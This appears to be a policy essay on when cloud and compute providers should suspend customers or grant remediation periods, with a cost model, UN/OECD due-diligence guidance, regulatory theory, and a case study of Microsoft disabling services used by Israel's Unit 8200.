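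Railway buys computing power and resells it, so it is a reseller in the broad sense. When Google suspended Railway's account, three million people lost a service. Even if 30 of them had been mining cryptocurrency, Google would have cut off 99,999 innocent users for every miner. Belo had the same problem on a smaller scale. If one employee had broken a rule, about 60 colleagues would have lost their access too.

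Google Cloud offers a narrower tool to companies in its reseller programme, which can suspend a single customer's billing account. That customer cannot create new machines but can still use and change those already running. The reseller can stop a suspect from expanding without shutting down the suspect's business or interrupting service for other customers. Google took no such intermediate step with Railway. It could have asked Railway to find and remove the offending user, if there was one, though it would have had to trust Railway to do so.

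Small customers can have users behind them as well. SSLMate, which sells security certificates for websites, describes a long dispute in *Google suspended SSLMate's Cloud account again*. The company regained access to its account after several emails, but two projects were still suspended, including one that its customers' systems relied on. A day later Google restricted its access again. In the meantime SSLMate had begun moving its domain names to another company. Railway reacted similarly and decided to keep Google only as a backup. Cutoffs can therefore drive away honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

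### When to skip the remediation period

Four quantities are enough for a rough rule on whether to suspend a flagged customer at once or give notice first:

- p is the chance that the breach is real.
- h is the harm it does per day.
- T is the length of the remediation period in days.
- c is the cost of cutting off a customer who did nothing wrong.

Assume that a real breach continues throughout the period and then ends, because the customer fixes it or the provider suspends the account. Assume also that an innocent customer can use the time to clear its name. Waiting then costs h × T if the breach is real and nothing if it is not, for an expected cost of p × h × T. Suspending at once costs nothing if the breach is real and c if it is not, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Immediate suspension is better when

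p × h × T > (1 − p) × c.

If p = 0.9, h = $1,000, T = 7 and c = $50,000, waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1,000 × 7 = $6,300, and suspending immediately has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50,000 = $5,000. The provider should therefore suspend at once. The decision is close, because the provider has to be at least 88% (c / (c + h × T)) sure that the breach is real to justify suspending immediately.

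Displacement can change whether immediate suspension is better than giving notice. If half the harm would immediately resume elsewhere, suspending without notice prevents only the other half, and the left side falls to $3,150. The right side stays at $5,000 because displacement doesn't change the harm to an innocent customer. Giving notice is then better, and the provider would have to be about 93% sure the customer was guilty before skipping it.

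The provider also chooses the length of the notice period. Without displacement, seven days' notice is slightly worse than immediate suspension in this example, but any period shorter than about five and a half days is better. With 24 hours' notice, the expected harm is only $900. The period has to be long enough for an innocent customer to notice the warning and for somebody at the provider to read the reply. Otherwise the provider will suspend the innocent customer anyway.

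Providers can easily overestimate p. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are breaking the rules, and its software catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 guilty customers and 999 innocent ones, so p is about 0.47 even though the software classifies about 99.9% of customers correctly. At that p, waiting costs about $3,300 and immediate suspension about $26,000. Human review should raise p, but how much depends on what the reviewer can see.

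The rule needs another term for a reseller, because the reseller's blameless users lose their service even when the breach is real. If their losses are $50,000 and the reseller would have removed the offender when asked, the expected cost of immediate suspension rises from $5,000 to 5,000 + 0.9 × 50,000 = $50,000, about eight times the cost of waiting a week. A provider should therefore require much more serious harm before suspending a company like Railway without notice than before suspending a single user. This argument fails if the reseller is complicit, since it would use the extra time to protect the offender.

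A provider can also lower c by correcting its mistakes faster. If quick appeals reduced the cost of a wrongful cutoff from $50,000 to $10,000, the right side would fall to $1,000 and immediate suspension would again be the better choice, even with half the harm moving elsewhere. Faster correction has limits, though, since Google lifted Railway's suspension in minutes and the outage still lasted eight hours.

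Providers may weigh these costs differently from an outsider because their contracts leave most of c with the customer. A provider that bore only a tenth of the $50,000 would compare $6,300 with $500 and suspend at once, even if half the harm moved elsewhere. The prospect of losing revenue partly protects a customer who pays $2 million a month, but not one who pays $20.

### What the rule leaves out

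Average daily harm is a poor measure of rare catastrophes. A one-in-10,000 chance each day of a billion-dollar disaster adds $100,000 a day to h. In the example, that would justify suspending immediately rather than giving even one day's notice. Providers can seldom estimate such a chance, and some harms, such as deaths, are hard to express in dollars. Providers can reasonably treat credible signs of mass harm as a separate category in which they act first. But a mistaken suspension can also do extreme harm if the account runs a hospital's software.

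If instant suspension deters other customers from misuse, the harm this prevents counts in favor of speed and should be added to the left side. The deterrent effect depends on their believing that the provider suspends customers who broke its policies. Those who think suspensions are close to random mainly learn to keep a second supplier.

The largest omission is partial restriction. Suppose the provider can switch off only the suspect activity, which stops 80% of the harm and costs an innocent customer $5,000 instead of $50,000. Over a seven-day remediation period, the remaining harm has an expected cost of $1,260 and the risk of a mistake adds $500. The total is $1,760, compared with $5,000 for immediate suspension and $6,300 for leaving everything on. If half of the harm stopped moves elsewhere, restriction prevents only 40% of the harm and its total rises to $4,280. That is still less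 than the $6,300 for leaving everything on. It is also less than the total for immediate suspension, which rises to $8,150 because $3,150 of harm resumes elsewhere.

A developer who lost service for more than a week after an intruder got into a project wrote, in *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, that Google should grant temporary, limited access so that owners can replace stolen keys and secure their projects. A full suspension may prevent customers from making the repairs the provider demands. Limited access would have to exclude whatever the intruder was using, and the provider would need to be confident that the person logging in was the owner.

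## The case for giving customers time to put things right

Under the main international standards on responsible business, a company should try to change a harmful business partner before dropping it. Research on how regulators get firms to comply supports the same approach, provided the regulator can credibly threaten harsher action. Both support giving a cloud customer time to fix the problem. But this approach works best when someone can check whether the partner has changed and the partner has something to lose, and a compute provider cannot always count on either condition.

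### What the UN and the OECD ask of companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover harm to people's rights by companies and the businesses they deal with. Under Principle 19, a company that causes harm should stop. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the wrongdoer's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm. A company has more room for judgement if it did not contribute to the harm but is directly linked to it because a business partner used the company's products or services to cause it.

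Under the UN's official commentary, a company with only a direct link to harm should use any leverage it has over its partner. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, perhaps by offering the partner training or incentives, or by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving could do.

The commentary also states that the worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. That sentence concerns "crucial" relationships, such as one with the only available supplier of something essential. A cloud customer is a buyer, so it would rarely fit that description, though a provider could feel just as dependent on a customer who brings in a third of its revenue. Principle 24 gives a broader reason to act faster on more severe harm. Under it, a company that cannot address every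 harm at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreparable.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, gives more practical advice. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018), the OECD describes three responses to a harmful partner: continuing the relationship while the partner fixes the problem, suspending it temporarily during that work, or leaving. So a suspension can be part of the repair and need not wait until repair has failed. The company should help the partner draw up a corrective action plan with clear deadlines and ways to measure improvement. Leaving is a last resort, which a company should consider in four situations:

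- Attempts to prevent or reduce severe harm have failed.
- Nobody can undo the harm.
- There is no reasonable prospect of change.
- The harm is severe and the partner does not act immediately.

Only the first of these requires a failed attempt at repair, so a "last resort" can come on the first day. Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, reproduced in *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25* by OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, staying is often preferable if the partner is improving or has a realistic prospect of doing so. The OECD also asks companies to consider how leaving might change the harm, which for a compute provider includes whether the misuse would move elsewhere.

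The OECD applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a voluntary framework whose intended readers include compute providers, cloud companies and chip makers. The OECD suggests that a company can put pressure on a customer after a sale by restricting services the AI system needs, such as updates or running servers, or by warning that it may end the relationship, and that it should check periodically that the harm has stopped. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the guidance useful but criticises it for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. Most of the OECD's examples are for companies that build or run AI systems. The OECD also suggests no number of days for a corrective action plan, so a compute provider has to choose its own deadlines.

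A provider also has to decide whether it is contributing to the harm, because a company that contributes should stop doing so, rather than only ask the customer to improve. The OECD says a contribution must be substantial, but making the harm easier can be enough. In one of its examples, a company contributes to harm by selling an AI system for monitoring workers to a customer whose record made abuse likely, and who uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. If a university buys the same system for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller did not substantially facilitate the harm, because it had no reason to expect that use.

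Renting out general-purpose chips will usually resemble the sale to the university. But the OECD notes that a company's involvement can change over time. A provider that receives solid evidence of abuse and keeps supplying the same service for months can no longer say it had no reason to expect the harm. A remediation period becomes harder to justify under the UN's principles the longer the disputed service keeps running.

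### Why regulators start with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. They drew on game theory and on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in industries such as coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes.

They recommend trying persuasion first. Persuasion is cheap, while punishment uses money that could pay for inspections. Most firms obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and a regulator that relies mainly on punishment loses their goodwill. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix.

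Persuasion alone fails, because firms that care only about profit will exploit it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore favour tit-for-tat, which John Scholz had already applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes it until it complies, and then cooperates again. Against a firm that always cheats, the regulator loses only one round. For a cloud company, that round is the remediation period, and the loss depends on how much harm the customer can do before the deadline.

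Tit-for-tat also needs a threat that firms believe. Some agencies have only one effective sanction, such as withdrawing a television station's licence, which is so drastic that they can hardly ever use it. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions, which in their example starts with persuasion and rises through a warning letter, a fine, prosecution and temporary suspension of a licence to its permanent loss. They expect most cases to end near the bottom because firms know the sanctions can escalate. A cloud company that can only suspend whole accounts has the same problem as the television regulator, especially with a customer like Railway, whose suspension cut off three million users.

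Some invented figures show why a milder sanction can be the stronger threat. Let B be what a customer gains by continuing the misuse, L what a sanction would cost it, and q the chance that the provider imposes the sanction. A customer that cares only about money will fix the problem if

q × L > B.

Suppose B is $30,000. Full suspension would cost the customer $200,000, but the provider so rarely suspends large customers that q is 5%. The expected cost is $10,000, which is less than B, so the customer carries on. A restriction would cost the customer only $60,000, but if the provider imposes one 80% of the time, the expected cost is $48,000, which is more than B, so the customer fixes the problem.

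Escalating the sanctions while a firm bargains with the regulator also removes the reward for stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that firms often gain by putting off compliance during such bargaining.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) calls the pyramid a considerable advance but describes situations it handles badly. If the risk is catastrophic, the regulator may have to start with the harshest sanctions. If most offenders in a group are known to ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Returning to persuasion after punishment is also difficult, because punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. Similarly, Railway and SSLMate both reduced their reliance on Google after it suspended them.

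In *Responsive regulation*, a summary of the theory, Braithwaite warns of another weakness, which is that money will corrupt dealings between a regulator and a business unless a third party takes part. A compute provider is more exposed to this than a government agency because the customers it polices also pay it.

### Applying these ideas to cloud services

The UN human rights office's B-Tech Project advises technology companies on following the Guiding Principles. Its paper *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers what customers do with a product. *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021) deals with harm that comes from how technology companies make their money. That concern applies to remediation periods, because a provider that bills by the hour earns money from the misuse while it waits.

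The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) summarises a discussion among technology companies and civil society experts about governments that use cloud and AI services in war. Because companies may be unable to see what a government does with their services, they should examine its human rights record and ask whether they would have any meaningful way to prevent misuse. Civil society experts recommended contracts that let the company withdraw if the government breaks the terms or international law, and warned that slow investigations can lead to deaths.

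A provider needs less time when a complaint is detailed. An allegation that names the product, the customer and the harm is much easier to investigate than a claim that a company's services are causing harm somewhere. Microsoft had that kind of detail in 2025, when it investigated allegations about an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud. With a detailed complaint, a provider can spend the remediation period fixing the problem instead of finding out what happened.

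The Global Network Initiative also gives the example of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the company resisted calls to cut off internet access to Russia, so that Russians could still reach information.

A provider's leverage depends partly on what the customer rents. A customer that has built its product from one cloud company's ready-made tools, such as speech transcription or face recognition, must rewrite much of its software to move, while one that rents bare machines can take its code to another provider fairly easily. But a company that sells ready-made tools also has more reason to know how customers might misuse them, so it is more likely to count as contributing to the misuse. So the providers best able to make a remediation period work often have the weakest case for leaving the disputed tool on during it.

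### A ladder for one customer

Suppose a company rents chips from a GPU cloud to run a voice-cloning service. Most of the service's users are audiobook publishers, but a bank discovers that fraudsters have used it to impersonate the bank's customers over the phone. The company also runs unrelated work in the same account. The provider could respond as follows.

| Step | Trigger | What the provider does | Deadline | Proof of remedy |
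|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The bank supplies recordings, dates and the name of the service | Shares the evidence and tells the customer to switch off cloning of new voices and keep its logs | 24 hours | The provider's staff sign up as ordinary users and cannot clone a new voice |
| Remediation period | The customer has switched off cloning | Leaves everything else running | 14 days | The customer lists the accounts it has closed and adds a check that speakers have consented; staff fail to get past the check in 50 attempts |
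| Restriction | The customer misses either deadline | Stops the machines that run the voice service and tells the customer to warn its users | 14 days | An outside auditor repeats the tests on a private copy of the service |
| Suspension | The customer has still not fixed the problem, or moves the service to other machines in the account | Blocks the account, except for limited access to make repairs | 30 days | The same audit, plus a list of every machine that ran the service |
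| Termination | The customer misses the last deadline, or falsifies evidence at any stage | Ends the contract and keeps its own records | None | Does not arise |

A customer that ignores every message loses its voice service after one day, its account after 15 and its contract after 45. A customer that switches off cloning but never repairs it loses the voice service on day 15, the account on day 29 and the contract on day 59. In both cases, cloning of new voices stops within about a day of the warning. The publishers get at least two weeks' notice before the provider suspends the whole account, though they may lose the voice service sooner. These deadlines are illustrative, and a provider would shorten them for more serious harm and lengthen them for repairs that take longer to build.

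Some breaches should skip the ladder and lead to immediate suspension:

- Attacks in progress and credible signs of mass harm or a threat to life. Waiting even a day could do damage that nobody can undo.
- Sexual images of children, because each new copy does further irreparable harm.
- Accounts that exist only for the misuse, such as one that a fraud ring opened with a stolen card. There is no legitimate service to repair.
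- A customer that returns under another name after a termination.
- Service that a law or court order forbids.

The provider should still hear a quick appeal in these cases, because it may have the wrong customer.

### Checking a repair without reading the customer's data

The ladder depends on evidence of whether the customer is complying, and a cloud company that cannot see content has little evidence of its own. Its meters might show that the customer is using fewer chips, but not whether the remaining work follows the rules. If the company relies on the customer's account of what it has fixed, it has the same problem as the British fisheries inspectors in Baldwin and Black's study. The inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and landings, so the quota system relied heavily on fishers reporting their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could determine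 how many breaches went undetected.

Testing the service from outside avoids reading private data, but it can miss rare failures. If staff fail to get past the consent check 50 times in a row, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such attempts would succeed, so a fraudster willing to try several hundred times might still get through. Outside tests also work only for services open to the public. A provider cannot, for example, sign up for a police force's internal surveillance system to check whether it still breaks the rules.

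New complaints provide another check, though a slow one. Suppose the bank traced two frauds a month to the service before the repair. If the repair did nothing and frauds happened at random, a fortnight with no new case would still occur about 39% of the time, but six weeks without one would occur only about 6% of the time. The provider could let cloning resume after the tests but keep the case open for six weeks, and impose the restriction immediately if the bank traced another fraud to the service. This method fails if victims do not know which service harmed them, as is common with surveillance.

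If outsiders can't test a customer's work, the provider could require an independent audit with access to the customer's systems. A customer's refusal would give the provider a reason to escalate its response, because the OECD's approach depends on measurable improvement, which a promise alone can't demonstrate.

### What a dishonest customer does with the notice

A violator that receives a warning learns that it may soon lose access to this provider, and it could use the remaining time to delete evidence or copy its data to another provider. At a steady 10 gigabits per second, copying 100 terabytes would take about 22 hours, which is within the ladder's first deadline.

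Suspending without notice prevents this only if the customer has no recent backup elsewhere. A professional criminal probably has one, while an honest customer may not, so sudden suspension can hurt the honest customer more. The provider can reduce the risk by saving the account's logs before it sends the warning. If its contract allows, it can also block bulk copying of the disputed data while leaving the rest available. It already meters traffic leaving its data centres, so it would see a sudden large transfer, though an honest customer frightened by the warning might make one too.

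### Customers who can easily leave

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote about regulators that a firm could not easily escape. A mining company, for example, cannot choose a more lenient inspector. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite writes that most markets are open to competitors, while regulatory power mostly is not. A cloud company can punish its customers as a regulator does, but they could move to a competitor.

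If the customer in the earlier example keeps a working copy with another provider, full suspension might cost it $20,000 instead of $200,000. That is less than the $30,000 it gains from the misuse, so even guaranteed suspension would not deter it. The remediation period would then only delay its departure.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* similarly warns that a government that loses its cloud service may turn to suppliers with weaker rules, while local people lose services they use for business or political organising. Cloud companies argue that they have more influence over such customers if they keep them. That could be true of a customer that depends on the provider's tools, but the companies also have a financial interest in saying so. A provider that makes this argument should be able to name something the customer changed because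 the provider pressed for it.

The UN and the OECD both suggest gaining leverage by working with others. If several providers agreed to ask new customers about past terminations, violators would find it harder to move to another provider. The agreement would have to comply with competition law, and it would also make moving harder for customers who had been terminated by mistake.

### Restricting the disputed service first

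Many of these problems shrink if the provider turns off the disputed service at once and applies the deadline only to the rest of the account. A provider that might be contributing to harm then stops contributing immediately, as the UN asks, and keeps its leverage over the customer. It can often confirm more easily that a service is off than that a repair works. Stalling also stops being profitable, because the customer no longer earns money from the service while it argues and loses money until it finishes the repair.

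The approach burdens honest users. In the voice-cloning example, publishers cannot add new narrators for up to two weeks because of fraud by strangers. The approach also does little about a customer that is ready to move to another provider, since the disputed service is the first thing that customer would restart there.

It also requires a service that the provider can separate from the customer's other work. A provider can stop a few machines if it knows which ones run the disputed service. If the customer runs all its work on one group of machines, only the customer can switch off part of it. The provider could require customers to keep high-risk services on separate machines from the start, though this would make their computing somewhat less efficient. Without that separation, the provider has to rely on the customer's cooperation or apply the rule for weighing speed against wrongful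 cutoffs to the whole account.

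## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The unit had reportedly used them to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft kept providing other services to the Israeli Ministry of Defense rather than suspending it as a customer. Microsoft acted seven weeks after a newspaper exposed the recordings, and by then the unit had apparently moved much of its data.

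### From a clean review to a cutoff

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* gives the fullest account of how the arrangement began. It came from a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Until then, the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people, and sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

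Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Microsoft told +972 Magazine that it had never known of anyone using its services to surveil civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

On 15 May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of its first review. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain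 why the review missed the recordings, which were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres. Some of the documents The Guardian later obtained were Microsoft's own, so the company already held relevant evidence when it cleared the ministry.

The joint investigation appeared on 6 August. The leaked documents suggested that by July the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

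On 15 August Microsoft opened a formal inquiry into what it called "additional and precise allegations", and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled services used by a unit within the ministry. Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with a final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left its September factual findings unchanged.

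### Finding a breach without opening the files

Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft set itself two rules for the inquiry. It does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open a customer's content in this kind of investigation. The investigators therefore worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Of the evidence they found, Microsoft has described only the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

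Storage bills alone could not establish a breach. They show how much data is stored and where, but 11,500 terabytes could hold phone calls, drone video or both. Reporters supplied the information about what the data contained. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its outside sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's internal emails may also have helped, since leaked documents describe daily contact between its engineers and the unit, but the company has not disclosed what it found in the emails.

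Microsoft has said publicly only that it found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports, citing The Guardian, that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had stated in August that Microsoft was not working with them on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its billing records.

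The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) concludes that exactly what the unit stored and how it used the material remain unknown, because nobody examined the files. This is a fair criticism of the final report, but a cloud company that keeps its privacy promise may not be able to do much better. The method's dependence on leaks is more worrying, because few customers are investigated by three news organisations with 11 inside sources.

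### What Microsoft disabled and what it left running

Israel's Ministry of Defense remained a Microsoft customer after what Microsoft calls a suspension. Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, but has never published a list of them. In June 2026 it was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure computing and AI services such as translation, and helping to defend Israel's networks against attack.

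The narrow restriction did not interrupt work that nobody had complained about. It also preserved some of Microsoft's leverage over the ministry, and UN Guiding Principle 19 asks companies to use such leverage. But the misuse could still move within Azure, because another army unit with a working subscription could take over the work that Unit 8200 could no longer do there. No report claims that this happened. However, Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had later investigated other units and found usage that it considered a breach of its terms. The final report mentions no other units.

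Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft describes this as part of reviewing a decision it had already made, so the services stayed off in the meantime. It has not published a deadline for the offer or a result.

The ministry had little reason to accept the offer. It would have had to describe an intelligence archive to a foreign company, and because Microsoft had promised not to look inside, it could have judged only what the ministry chose to provide. Moving the data may have been easier. Microsoft notes that, according to public reporting, the ministry apparently planned to transfer it to a competing cloud.

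### Where the recordings went

Most of the evidence of displacement comes from people who would not give their names, and it varies in strength.

| Claim | Who made it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings left the Netherlands within days of the August article | Several anonymous sources | Moderate |
| Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon | Anonymous intelligence sources | Moderate for the plan, weak for a completed move |
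| The unit had backed up its data | Israeli military officials | Moderate |
| The cutoff did no operational harm | Israeli military officials | Weak |
| Defence units moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google | Unattributed estimates | Moderate for a general shift, weak for the recordings |

The sources who described the archive's departure from the Netherlands put its size at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Moving that much in a week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, which is possible between large data centres. Microsoft's meters would have recorded such a transfer, so the company could confirm or refute the claim, but it has published nothing on the point. The data may also have left the Netherlands but stayed with Microsoft, which held Israeli military data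 in two other countries. However, Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* cites "various accounts" that the unit had withdrawn its data from Microsoft altogether before the cutoff.

Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied holding the recordings. It did not reply to The Guardian, or to CBS News before publication. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to Amazon about its human rights commitments and received no acknowledgement. Amazon and Google have held a cloud contract with the Israeli government since 2021, and +972 Magazine had reported before the cutoff that the army kept some internal data on Amazon's cloud. These ties make Amazon a plausible destination for the recordings, but they do not show that the recordings went there. Microsoft's remark about a competing cloud adds little evidence, because Microsoft cited press reports rather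 than its own records.

Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had anticipated the cutoff and backed up its data, and that "there is no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF" (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). On the record, the ministry said more vaguely that it had acted "through all required methods" to avoid harm (All Israel News, *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*). An army would probably offer such reassurance whether or not it was true. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, published when the news broke, warned instead that the block could harm Israel's security.

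A court case in the United States later cast doubt on the claim of a complete backup. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an October 2026 secondhand report on the court filings, Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach certain original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. If the report is accurate, some recordings were still on Azure when Microsoft acted. The unit may have copied its archive and left the originals behind, or its backup may not have covered the Shin Bet's files. The Shin Bet may also have been unwilling to hand over originals from an intelligence system and used Microsoft's block as an excuse.

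In May 2026 Globes cited estimates that defence computing units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google over the preceding months, and still relied on Microsoft mostly for basic products such as desktop software. The timing fits a reaction to the cutoff, but the Israeli government had been encouraging public bodies to move to Amazon and Google since 2021, so some of those units would have left Microsoft anyway. The estimates also don't distinguish the phone recordings from ordinary military computing.

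Unit 8200 probably kept most of its archive and moved it elsewhere. It is much less certain how the harm the programme does there compares with the harm it did before. Microsoft's engineers had helped build a system specifically for the unit, and Ynetnews expected that moving to a new provider, adapting the software and retraining staff could take months. The surveillance may therefore have worked less well for a while. In the longer run the unit may be harder to stop, because Amazon's and Google's agreements are believed to be difficult for the companies to cancel unilaterally, according to Globes.

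The programme might have continued even if every cloud company had refused to serve the unit. One source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. A unit with that budget could build its own data centre, though that would take time.

### Seven weeks of unplanned notice

The cutoff came fifty days after The Guardian's article. The military had probably begun to prepare before the article appeared. The reporters had asked both Microsoft and the IDF for comment before publishing. According to Ynetnews, a senior cyber defence officer answered "Of course" when journalists asked, more than two months before the cutoff, whether the army was ready for American technology companies to stop supplying it.

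Those 50 days were in effect a remediation period without the safeguards. Microsoft announced no deadline, no demand that the unit stop recording, and no requirement that it preserve logs. At a steady 15 gigabits per second, the unit could have transferred all 8,000 terabytes elsewhere in that time.

If the data left within days of 6 August, even a suspension on 15 August, when Microsoft opened its inquiry, might have come too late. To be sure of suspending access before the archive was moved, Microsoft would have had to act on the day of publication, based on a newspaper article that contradicted its own review from 12 weeks earlier. A mistaken suspension would have cut off an intelligence agency during a war, possibly from information about planned attacks.

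Microsoft could have blocked bulk copying and deletion while leaving the recordings searchable. The unit could then have kept looking for threats during the investigation, though it could also have continued any abuse. It is unclear whether Microsoft's contract with the ministry allowed such a block, and Israel would surely have objected to an American company preventing it from moving its intelligence.

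Such a freeze might also have preserved evidence for regulators. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties accuses Microsoft of facilitating war crimes and obscuring evidence of illegal data processing. The council complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland. If the recordings have left Europe, the commission will find it harder to establish what they were.

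Even a perfectly timed seizure would only have set the programme back. At The Guardian's ratio of data to audio, 8,000 terabytes is about 140 million hours of calls. If the unit really recorded a million calls an hour and they averaged two minutes, it could gather that much again in about six months, if it had somewhere to store the recordings. But the unit would have permanently lost the older calls, which are valuable to an agency looking for something to hold against a person years later.

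Microsoft's larger failure was in detecting the misuse. The unit had reportedly been using Azure for these recordings since 2022, so even an immediate response to the article would have shortened about three years of use by only seven weeks.

### What followed for Microsoft

In early May 2026 Microsoft announced the departure of Alon Haimovich, who had run its Israeli sales office for four years. Globes links his departure to an internal investigation, in which a team from headquarters travelled to Israel to examine the sales department's work with the ministry, amid claims that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the Israeli office's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft declined to comment on that account, and The Decoder notes that the final report omits the departures.

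In that report Microsoft commits itself to five changes:

1. A stronger human rights review before it signs contracts connected with national security.
2. A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its usage and national security policies, to take account of events such as a war or a change in the scope of a project.
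4. Better guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice and when to report a concern.
5. More ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

None of these measures lets Microsoft see more of what customers store. The last two rely on employees to notice and report misuse, which makes sense if the leaks are accurate. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's Israeli executives did not "have to be a genius" to work out what the unit was storing. The review of security clearances could matter most, because an employee cleared to work on a secret project may be unable to tell headquarters about it, and an anonymous channel would not help much then. Microsoft did not set a time limit for acting on a credible allegation, so the next inquiry could also take seven weeks.

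The commercial damage is hard to measure. Before the war, Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents. Microsoft's wider contract with the ministry is due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue, but on a smaller scale.

The restriction may also have affected a criminal case unrelated to Microsoft's dispute. US prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan arrested in Louisiana in 2025, of assembling an armed group to join the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Their evidence includes intercepted calls. In transcripts filed in court, he tells an associate that morning to "get ready", as reported by Tress in *Gaza terrorists heard joking during Oct. 7 attack*. The Shin Bet had collected 50 recordings and given six to the FBI. After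 learning that Israeli authorities could no longer reach the originals, al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt authentication of the six copies. The Yeshiva World had found no ruling on the request by mid-October, and its account does not suggest that anyone deleted the originals. A provider could reduce this kind of damage by letting a suspended customer retrieve specific files for a court under supervision, but no report mentions such an arrangement in this case.

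### Critics who wanted more, and critics who wanted less

Human rights groups welcomed the cutoff but considered it too narrow. The day after Smith's announcement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, EFF and three other organisations wrote to Microsoft, urging it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service contributing to abuses, and end the relationship where it found abuses (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025). Amnesty International (2025) made a similar demand and called on other cloud providers to act.

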